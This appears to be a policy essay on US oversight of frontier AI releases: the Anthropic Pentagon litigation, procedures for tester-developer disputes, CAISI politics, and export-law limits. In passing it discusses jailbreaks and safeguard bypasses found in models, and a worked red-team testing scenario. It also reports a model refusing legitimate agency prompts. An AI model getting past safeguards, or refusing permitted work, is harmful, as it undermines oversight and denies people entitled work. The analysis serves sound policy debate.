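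The courts also saw the technology differently. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. Katsas worried that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. These views are compatible because a developer that can't change the installed version can still train the next one differently.

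There is little evidence that this had happened to a military system. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can unintentionally interfere with official work, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. The department's own tests should catch many such refusals.

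The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition challenging that decision (Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that it got less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

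The government has also appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it can't stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

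### Elected authority and the right to refuse

The case for elected authority starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The case is also practical, because commanders have to know in advance what a system will do, and a department with dozens of suppliers can't easily plan around a different list of forbidden uses for each one.

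Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks, so the department could not replace it immediately.

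A developer knows things about its model that the buyer does not. Amodei told the department that he based his proposals on how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing its operational expertise. If the developer refuses, the government can still buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said.

Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that expects such a penalty might stop building safeguards into its models, including those that protect everyone else.

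"All lawful uses" is a weaker appeal to democracy than it sounds, because the executive branch often interprets the limits on its own power, sometimes in secret. Congress is also elected, and if it passed a law authorizing autonomous weapons under stated conditions, the claim that a company was overriding the voters by refusing to support them would be much stronger than it was when Anthropic refused a contract clause Hegseth wanted. If Congress banned those uses, Anthropic's restrictions would be unnecessary.

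The two sides disagree less about refusal than they appear to. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and Judge Lin accepts that the department may choose its supplier. Either side should therefore be able to stop doing business with the other, after a handover period during which the old terms apply. The government could exclude the product from its own systems, including those contractors run for it. Anything harsher, such as barring contractors from unrelated business with the developer, should require evidence of sabotage or deception.

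The D.C. Circuit majority saw less difference between a designation and an ordinary termination. It reasoned that ending the contract on the same security grounds would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. That may be true if officials publicly call the company a threat in both cases. But they could instead end a contract by saying that the two sides did not agree on terms.

### Whether a power to block includes a power to compel

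A government's power to stop a release does not include the power to order one. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but it can't make a company sell a drug the company considers unsafe. The developer keeps its veto, so a model is released only if both the government and the developer consider it safe enough. If officials could also compel a release, they could override the developer's judgment, and OpenAI might not have been able to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra when it did badly on safety tests.

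The government would need a separate legal basis to compel a developer to comply. The Defense Production Act might provide one, but its regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that Anthropic had just dropped most of its other restrictions in negotiation. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so the courts did not have to decide.

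What officials compel a developer to do also matters. Forcing it to provide an existing model takes away its choice of customer, but forcing it to remove refusals that it trained into the model may require it to build a new model, with risks that nobody has tested.

An emergency might justify forcing a developer to provide access to a model. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals and only one unreleased model can find the flaws they use. Congress could let the government order the developer to give named defenders access for a few weeks, with payment and protection from liability for harm the developer had warned about. The order should never extend to a public launch or to publishing the weights. Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 of June 5 takes a milder approach to the same need. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with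 industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals.

### When a tester will not sign

A tester who believes a model is dangerous may have a superior who wants to approve it. The tester's mildest response is to record a dissent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, lets employees refuse to concur with a document and attach their reasons. An AI law could give testers the same right and require that their dissents reach the decision-maker unedited. A ban on demoting or reassigning dissenters would protect this right, but it would also help make dissents routine, and reviewers who dissent often attract less attention than those who rarely do.

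Testers can also refuse to certify that a model passed. Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*. A vice president in Utah signed instead. Thiokol removed McDonald from his job after he testified about the launch decision, and gave him a senior role again only after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

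Frances Kelsey of the FDA had more success with thalidomide, a sedative whose American application reached her in 1960. Under the law at the time, the drug could go on sale unless the agency objected within 60 days. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until reports of severe birth defects arrived from Europe. Her refusal worked because her superiors backed her against the manufacturer and nobody approved the drug in her place.

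However, if any tester could veto a model by refusing to sign the test report, more models would be wrongly blocked. A refusal should instead lead to a second review. The head of the testing unit could then approve the report, but only in their own name and with written reasons for overruling the tester.

Publishing is riskier for the tester. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers CAISI employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but not if they publicly disclose classified information. It does not cover NSA employees, who are protected mainly when they go to an inspector general, the congressional intelligence committees or another approved channel. A separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorization. Outside evaluators usually depend on their contracts with the developer, and the whistleblower section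 of California's SB 53 covers developers' employees but not contractors.

A law could avoid much of this risk by requiring the testing unit to publish a summary of every finding, along with any dissent, by a set date, so that testers would rarely need to leak anything. The unit could withhold the prompts that make a jailbreak work until the developer has fixed it.

A tester can always resign, but resignations often come after the decision, when they can change little. In 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm judged its main evidence inadequate, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021. Three advisers resigned, which drew attention to the decision but did not reverse it. For a resignation to be useful, the tester should keep the right to speak to Congress and to an inspector general, whatever confidentiality agreement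 they signed.

### From a finding to a decision

Most disputes over a release could go through the same eight steps.

1. The testers send the developer a written finding. It specifies the version of the model, the test, the number of attempts, the results, the harm they fear and what change would satisfy them.
2. The developer replies in writing within about three days. It can accept the finding, offer a fix or explain which part of the test it disputes.
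3. Both teams rerun the disputed test together. Before they start, they agree on the version, the time allowed, the scoring and which results would confirm or refute the finding.
4. They sign a list of what they still dispute and sort it into facts, predictions and standards.
5. The model stays at its current stage, or goes to a slightly larger group of vetted users if both sides agree that this is safe.
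6. A panel of three experts answers the factual questions on the list. Each side picks one member from a standing list of people with security clearances, and those two pick the third.
7. One official, whom the law names by position and who did not run the tests, decides.
8. The official publishes reasons that address the finding, the reply, the panel's answers and any dissent. A classified annex can hold what the public may not see.

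The joint rerun deserves most of the effort. If two separate tests conflict, nobody can tell whether the model or the method caused the difference. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, when two equally good reviewers disagree, there is about a one-in-six chance that the model is unsafe. That is too high to ignore, and a few days of joint work could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

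Disagreements are harder to resolve when the test is classified. The NSA may not want to show the test to the developer, partly because the developer could train the model to pass it. A few of the developer's engineers with clearances could watch the testers rerun it without sharing the questions with their colleagues. If that is too risky, the testers could build an unclassified version of similar difficulty and see whether it gives the same result.

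Sorting the list also keeps the panel from deciding questions that belong to the official. In the Fable dispute, experts could have judged what the bypass let attackers do. But they have no special authority on whether a small hole in a very strong model's safeguards is acceptable, so the official should decide that under the standard in the law. Panelists will be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or hope to. Panelists should disclose these ties, and none should come from the developer's direct competitors.

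### How export licensing settles disputes

American export licensing already has an escalation procedure with deadlines. President Clinton set it up in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995, for cases where the Commerce Department and the departments of State, Defense and Energy disagree about a license application.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce sends the application to the other departments | 9 days |
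| Recommendation | Each department recommends approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal to the president |

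These limits add up to 90 days, the order's overall limit for resolving a case or sending it to the president.

Two features would work well for AI. A department that misses its deadline loses its objection, so no agency can block an export by ignoring it. Appeals also need the backing of progressively more senior officials. A dispute reaches the advisory committee only if a Senate-confirmed official appeals in writing and cites the legal basis, which discourages departments from escalating disputes they don't care much about.

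But the procedure settles disagreements among agencies, and the exporter has no right to escalate. No stage requires anyone to repeat a disputed test. As with CFIUS, the hardest cases go to the president. Ninety days is also too long at the pace of frontier releases. An AI version could keep the named officials and written appeals, but have one stage instead of three. The disputed test would be rerun before that stage.

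The procedure would not have helped Anthropic on June 12, because it applies to license applications, not to letters like Lutnick's. The deadlines would have started only once Anthropic applied for a license.

### A hypothetical dispute over 30 days

In a hypothetical case, fifty vetted partners already have a model, and its developer wants to release it to the public on day 30, running it on the developer's own computers. The law allows this if skilled attackers can get past the safeguards and obtain a working attack on an unpatched flaw in no more than 10% of attempts. The developer must show that the model meets this standard, and it reports that attackers succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts.

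On day 8 the government's testers send a written finding that they succeeded 18 times in 100. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the two tests probably differed in some important way. On day 11 the developer replies that the testers used an older classifier and allowed eight hours per attempt instead of one.

On day 12, the teams agree to use the current classifier, because customers will get that one, and to allow eight hours, because real attackers can be patient. Each team makes 100 attempts on software that neither has used before, and a scorer who doesn't know which team made each attempt judges the results. The teams also agree that the finding stands if the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of success rates reasonably consistent with the results) is above 10%, and is rejected if the whole interval is below 10%. The results come in on day 18.

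| Result of the rerun | Successes in 200 attempts | 95% interval | What happens on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the finding | 36 (18%) | 13% to 24% | No public launch; the partners keep access under closer monitoring |
| Refutes the finding | 8 (4%) | 2% to 8% | The public launch goes ahead |
| Fails to settle it | 22 (11%) | 7% to 16% | A larger vetted group gets access; the public launch waits for up to 30 more days |

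If the rerun confirms the finding, the developer knows what to fix. It can submit a better classifier and repeat the test on new software without starting a new 30-day review. The official can approve the launch as soon as the model passes, even before day 30.

If the rerun refutes the finding, the testers withdraw it or record a dissent. An official who still wants to block the model must name another danger and give evidence for it. The older classifier was probably the main reason for the government's high result, since the rerun kept the longer time limit. In future, the testers should check that they have the version customers will get.

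The unsettled case is the hardest. On day 19 the teams list their remaining disagreement, and the panel has until day 25 to study the 22 successful attacks. If, for example, 17 of them exploited the same weakness in the classifier, the developer could fix it and run the test again. If the successes had no common cause, more attempts might not settle the disagreement in time. With a true success rate of 11%, the teams would need roughly 3,800 attempts to expect an interval entirely above 10%, and more if attacks on the same program tend to succeed or fail together.

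On day 27, the official postpones the public launch because the developer has not shown that the model meets the standard. The official still lets 500 more vetted organizations use the model from day 30, and explains in writing what the developer must show by day 60 and what the testers will look for in the new users' activity. If the developer had wanted to publish the weights, the same 11% would have been a reason to give no one else access to them.

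## Written rules that keep politics out of the decision

Whoever makes the final decision on a disputed release will probably work in the White House or answer to it. Politicians should have a say in these decisions, because no test can determine how much danger a country should accept for a useful technology. A written procedure should leave that choice to them while making it hard to use a safety review to reward friends or punish critics.

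### Legitimate politics and interference

A president who thinks the country should take more risks with AI to stay ahead of China may tell reviewers to apply a looser standard. Voters can judge that choice, and a later president can reverse it. Political interference, by contrast, occurs when an official changes the result for one model for a reason that the standard does not include. One way to check for it is to imagine the same test results in a different month, for another developer's model. If the decision would change, something other than safety probably affected it.

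A developer's past conduct complicates this check. A company that ignored its last three warnings is a worse risk than one that fixed each problem within hours, and officials gave a similar reason for their June order against Anthropic. Officials can fairly consider conduct if the standard lists it and they record what the company did. Otherwise, they may act on a grudge and justify it by saying the company can't be trusted.

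| What happened | What the files would probably contain |
|---|---|
| A legitimate choice about risk | A general standard, signed and dated before the case, that the next developer also has to meet |
| A favor | Skipped tests or a shortened review soon after a private conversation, while a rival with similar results had to wait |
| Punishment | A harsher measure than others received for a similar finding, with reasons that officials wrote afterwards or kept changing |
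| Electoral timing | A decision that officials moved to one side of an election without new evidence |

None of these signs is proof, because a real emergency also shortens reviews, and officials new to a technology will treat similar cases differently by accident. Several departures from normal procedure in the same case are better evidence, especially if they all favor the same result.

### CAISI in 2026

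In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realized Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story. Burns would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models, which was a legitimate concern. But he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, so removing him altogether looks more like hostility toward the company than a precaution.

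In May White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times describes this as a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and others were annoyed that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. So the motive may have been rivalry within the administration and concern about secrecy, with no particular company in mind. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about the halt that Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, received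 on June 26.

CAISI still published some assessments during the halt. On July 17 it released one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (CAISI, 2026), and six days later it and UK AISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But in August Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to Lutnick that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

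Both July reports are about Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report compares the model with the strongest American ones as a group, without naming them. CAISI has a reason to withhold the names, because American developers let it test their models voluntarily and share confidential information. Even so, readers learn that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but can't find out how any named American rival's safeguards performed.

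Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. That month the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new program for coordinating reports of software flaws across the government.

In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though neither official described an altered finding. Informal reporting is itself a problem, because a spoken request to soften a report may leave no record for an investigator to find.

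Others think that working closely with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. An independent tester can't protect the public if officials don't consult it, and CAISI lacked influence in June. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers AISI the more influential of the two institutes.

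The argument about money is weaker. Transformer reports that $10 million of CAISI's $15 million budget for this year comes from Congress. The rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the executive branch runs. White House support could help CAISI get such loans, which make up a third of its budget, but the White House can also refuse the next one.

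CAISI's director could brief the White House every day with little risk to the center's independence if nobody there could change a finding after the testers had signed it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June, would make CAISI harder to abolish by writing its functions into law and raising its funding to $20 million. To prevent a repeat of this year's events, the law would also have to protect the director and require publication.

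### The unpublished framework

The White House has kept its August framework for reviewing models secret, although it went through it with AI companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). The White House argued that some tests could involve classified information, but a spokesperson also said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports.

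Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group argues that an administration with a history of playing companies off against one another should not choose in secret which models are released and which customers get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

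In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what they are:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for internal deliberations and privileged advice.
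- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority. It withheld this as privileged.
- Officials sent 28 messages to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite the September agreement. The government did not necessarily break a promise, because an agency that agrees to search for fewer records normally keeps its right to withhold what it finds.

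Companies have a fair claim to keep their customer lists confidential, and an adversary could use a list of the organizations testing a powerful hacking tool. Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. The exemption for deliberations does not normally protect a policy that officials have adopted, although a separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. Companies that attended the August meetings also know what the framework requires, while a newcomer preparing its first frontier model may not.

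The 28 messages would be the most useful for detecting favoritism. The first is from June 25, the day Altman told his staff that the government was approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one. The description of partners as "cleared" supports his account. The government could publish how many customers each developer proposed, how many were rejected and why, without naming them. Congress could then ask for an explanation if one developer's partners were rejected far more often than another's.

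On August 3, five Democratic senators suggested a way to handle the secrecy by asking the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* also reports their warning that customers may switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can cut off American ones without notice.

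### Fable 5 and GPT-5.5

Sexton argues that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but met a very different response, and asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. His evidence on capabilities is thin because he cites only a blog post by the software company MindStudio, which compares the two as coding assistants and does not show how well they attack computer systems. Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as less capable than Fable.

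The evidence on jailbreaks is more favorable to Sexton. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, and no public order followed. Yet Fable went offline in June over a bypass that Anthropic considered narrow. A fair comparison depends on whether OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak before customers could use the model, and whether American officials knew about it.

GPT-5.6 is a better comparison because officials reportedly considered it on par with Mythos. OpenAI was limited to selected partners for 13 days and Fable was offline for 19, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions. The methods differed much more, since the government made a request to OpenAI but issued a legal order to Anthropic. This may be partly because Fable was already public and, according to officials, Anthropic had refused to withdraw it voluntarily.

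The available evidence does not show that officials punished Anthropic, but the feud and Burns's removal make it reasonable to suspect they did. Four kinds of evidence could settle the question.

The first is a test of both models' cyber abilities with their safeguards switched off. CAISI may already have the results. For the Kimi K3 report, it and AISI tested American models this way on 41 tasks attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, and on a simulated company network. Four publicly released closed models completed the network attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. If Fable and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well, the government's argument that Fable was in a class of its own would fail.

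Testers would also need to measure what each jailbreak let an attacker do, using the same targets and the same number of attempts.

Officials' messages from June 11 and 12 could show what they knew when they acted. Messages showing that they discussed test results and considered milder steps would help the government. Messages about Anthropic's politics, or about teaching the company a lesson, would support Sexton. Transformer describes the Fable decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others, including business leaders. It also reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. If this is right, what happened to Anthropic depended partly on who had influence with the president, even if nobody wanted to punish the company.

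Officials will eventually receive a similar report about another developer's model. If it is as strong as Fable and they ask for a patch but let the model stay online, they should have to explain why they treated the two differently.

### Plan B and the Covid-19 vaccines

Two decisions at the FDA show how a written procedure can reveal political pressure or withstand it.

The FDA approved Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, for prescription sale in 1999. In 2003 the manufacturer applied to sell it without a prescription. The agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor, and its reviewers agreed. In May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug center, rejected the application because there was too little data on girls under 16.

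The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that the Plan B rejection was unusual in several ways. The officials who would normally have signed it disagreed with it and did not sign. Senior managers were more involved than in similar cases, and witnesses gave conflicting accounts of whether the managers had decided before the staff finished their reviews. Galson also relied on a concern about the maturity of younger teenagers that the agency had not applied to other drugs. Advisers had considered 23 such applications since 1994, and Plan B's was the only one the FDA turned down after they recommended approval.

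In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman of the federal court in Brooklyn treated these departures from normal practice, along with evidence of White House pressure, as signs that the FDA had not acted in good faith, although Galson maintained that the decision had been his own. Korman ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B without a prescription and to reconsider the remaining limits.

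The next override, in December 2011, was public. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had concluded that girls of any age could safely use a newer version of the drug without a prescription, but Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her in a signed memo, arguing that the data did not cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman compared this reason with how the government treated other drugs and ruled that the decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. He ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions.

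The signed documents made the second case much easier to examine, since lawyers did not have to reconstruct who had overruled whom. But Sebelius's decision stood for 16 months, which is longer than many AI models stay on the market. Both rulings came from the same judge, who by 2013 already had reason to distrust the government. Another judge might have given Sebelius more benefit of the doubt.

In the vaccine case, the FDA protected its standard before it had to make a decision. In September 2020 it wanted to publish guidance on what companies would have to show to get emergency authorization for a Covid-19 vaccine. Half of the trial participants would need at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, which made authorization before the November 3 election practically impossible. The White House held up the guidance. On October 6 the FDA posted the criteria online in briefing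 papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day.

Trump called the new rules a "political hit job". The two-month requirement did affect the election timetable, but it applied to every manufacturer and had a medical reason, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks. Pfizer applied on November 20, and the FDA authorized its vaccine on December 11. That day, according to press reports, the White House chief of staff told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize it by evening or resign. Hahn disputed this account. Even if it is true, Pfizer had already met the published standard and the advisers had voted in favor, so the pressure could change the timing by only a day or so.

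A published standard can still be wrong. People were dying of Covid-19 during those two months, and a shorter wait might have saved lives. But critics could challenge specific criteria, and a politician who wanted a shorter wait would have had to propose it for every company.

### Eight rules for a release law

| Rule | Abuse it prevents | How officials could evade it | What to do when material is secret |
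|---|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria beforehand | Changing the standard for one company | Write vague criteria and keep the real ones in private guidance | Publish the harms covered and the level that fails; classify the test questions |
| Publish the tester's finding before the decision | Rewriting the finding to fit the decision | Press staff to soften drafts, or delay the report | Publish a short summary; give the inspector general a sealed full copy |
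| Require signed reasons for any override | Overruling testers anonymously | Use stock phrases, or make a "request" instead of an order | Publish the official's name and the result; put the evidence in a classified annex |
| Log outside contacts | Private lobbying | Use personal phones and go-betweens | Publish dates and companies; seal the names of people who report flaws |
| Require recusal | Decisions by people with a stake in the result | Grant waivers, or act through a subordinate | Announce the recusal without the private details |
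| Treat like models alike | Singling out a company | Call every model unique | Let reviewers with clearances compare the models |
| Protect the tester's term | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Leave the post empty or cut the budget | Give the reasons for a removal to Congress in closed session |
| Have an inspector general review decisions later | Bias that is visible only across several cases | Dismiss the inspector general, or move decisions to the White House | Use auditors with clearances and publish an unclassified summary |

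**Criteria.** Unless the government publishes its criteria, nobody can tell whether an official departed from them, which makes most of the other rules hard to enforce. A law should let the government change its criteria at any time, but the changes should apply only to models that developers submit afterwards. If officials need an exception for a danger nobody foresaw, they should sign a description of the danger and propose a general rule for it within, say, 30 days.

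**Findings.** The Government Accountability Office could not establish whether managers had rejected Plan B before the reviews were complete. A dated copy of the finding, deposited at least a day before the decision, would settle a dispute about which came first. Superiors should be allowed to comment on a draft only in writing, and their comments should be kept on file. A publication date fixed by law would keep a White House official from stopping publication with an instruction like the one in June.

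**Overrides.** Officials should have to give reasons for overruling a finding in either direction, including when they allow the release of a model the testers considered dangerous. A White House request should count as a decision if a developer could reasonably expect a penalty for refusing. Otherwise, the rule would not cover the restrictions on GPT-5.6. The reasons should address the testers' results. Lutnick signed his June letter to Anthropic, but it cited no test result the company could answer.

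**Contacts.** For many pending decisions, the Federal Communications Commission requires lobbyists who speak to its officials to file a summary of the conversation, generally within two business days. A similar rule for AI would have put Andy Jassy's calls about Fable on file, along with those from at least five other companies. The rule should not discourage such warnings, which may be accurate even when the caller has a commercial interest. It should also cover White House officials who contact the testers, since pressure from inside the government can matter as much as a company's lobbying.

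**Recusal.** Federal law already bars most officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. An AI law could also bar testers from decisions about a former employer for a set period, perhaps two years. Because there are only about five frontier developers, this would exclude some experts from a large share of the work, so CAISI would need a deputy who could take over. CAISI would still lose less expertise than if it dismissed everyone who has worked at a developer.

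Each decision should name the two or three most similar models, state how officials treated them and explain any difference in treatment. It should also compare how quickly each developer fixed earlier problems, so that officials can take conduct into account openly. Officials could rate a jailbreak before they learn whose model it affects. The model's style may reveal this, so they could work from a table of success rates and false alarms, which usually would not.

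After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the law may be able to protect a tester from being fired before their term ends only if the tester can't block releases. That protection also would not have prevented the vacancy after Fall resigned. The law should therefore name a career deputy who takes over automatically, and require 30 days' notice to Congress before the tester is removed.

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could examine every block and override within 60 days and compare the treatment of all developers once a year. This would come too late to save a particular launch, but officials who expect an audit have a reason to keep proper files. Inspectors general may need protection too, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The White House has no inspector general, so none could review the National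 Cyber Director's part in restricting GPT-5.6. Congress could assign such cases to the Government Accountability Office and give its auditors a legal right to the files.

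## Appeals and the legal limits on a veto

A developer can hold officials to written rules only if someone with power over those officials will hear its complaint. Lutnick based his June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a law that keeps most complaints out of court. The Constitution still limits such orders, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays on the market.

### The export law behind the June order

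Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Its regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters like Lutnick's to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The article calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. The letter could also affect customers' own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg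 Traurig warned companies to check for internal tools that passed foreign employees' requests to the models.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits easily. The first, a military intelligence rule, allows BIS, the bureau Kessler heads, to notify a company individually that it needs a license. But the rule concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology, but federal law requires the government to first identify the technology through a process that includes public comment. Four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed that process and what would get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

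It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but distinguishes three things it might control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix a jailbreak.
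- An answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking all foreign users only if the safeguards could not stop such answers.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them.

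Harvard Law Review is more skeptical, noting that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. The strength of this comparison depends on how much of a model's ability can be copied from its answers, which no court has considered.

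### Why courts rarely review export orders

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision as unlawful, arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. In *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review and from the act's requirements for public notice and comment.

A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Patricia Millett (2022) explained that the company must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review, that no other procedure is available, and that the agency plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary legal mistake is not enough. Millett repeated an earlier court's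 description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. FedEx had objected to penalties for shipments it did not know were illegal, and it lost.

Eleven days later the same court ruled against a Chinese textile company. Commerce had put Changji Esquel on its export blacklist in 2020 over forced labor, which the company denied. Changji argued that the law allowed listing over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Gregory Katsas (2022) relied on a clause that lets the secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute, unless another law prohibits it. He also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs.

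Commerce could use the same clause to defend an order against an AI model. Anthropic would have to prove that Commerce blatantly violated the statute by treating internet access to the model as an export. Anthropic might have a better argument that Commerce skipped the comment period, but Commerce would answer that Congress expressly allowed interim controls by letter.

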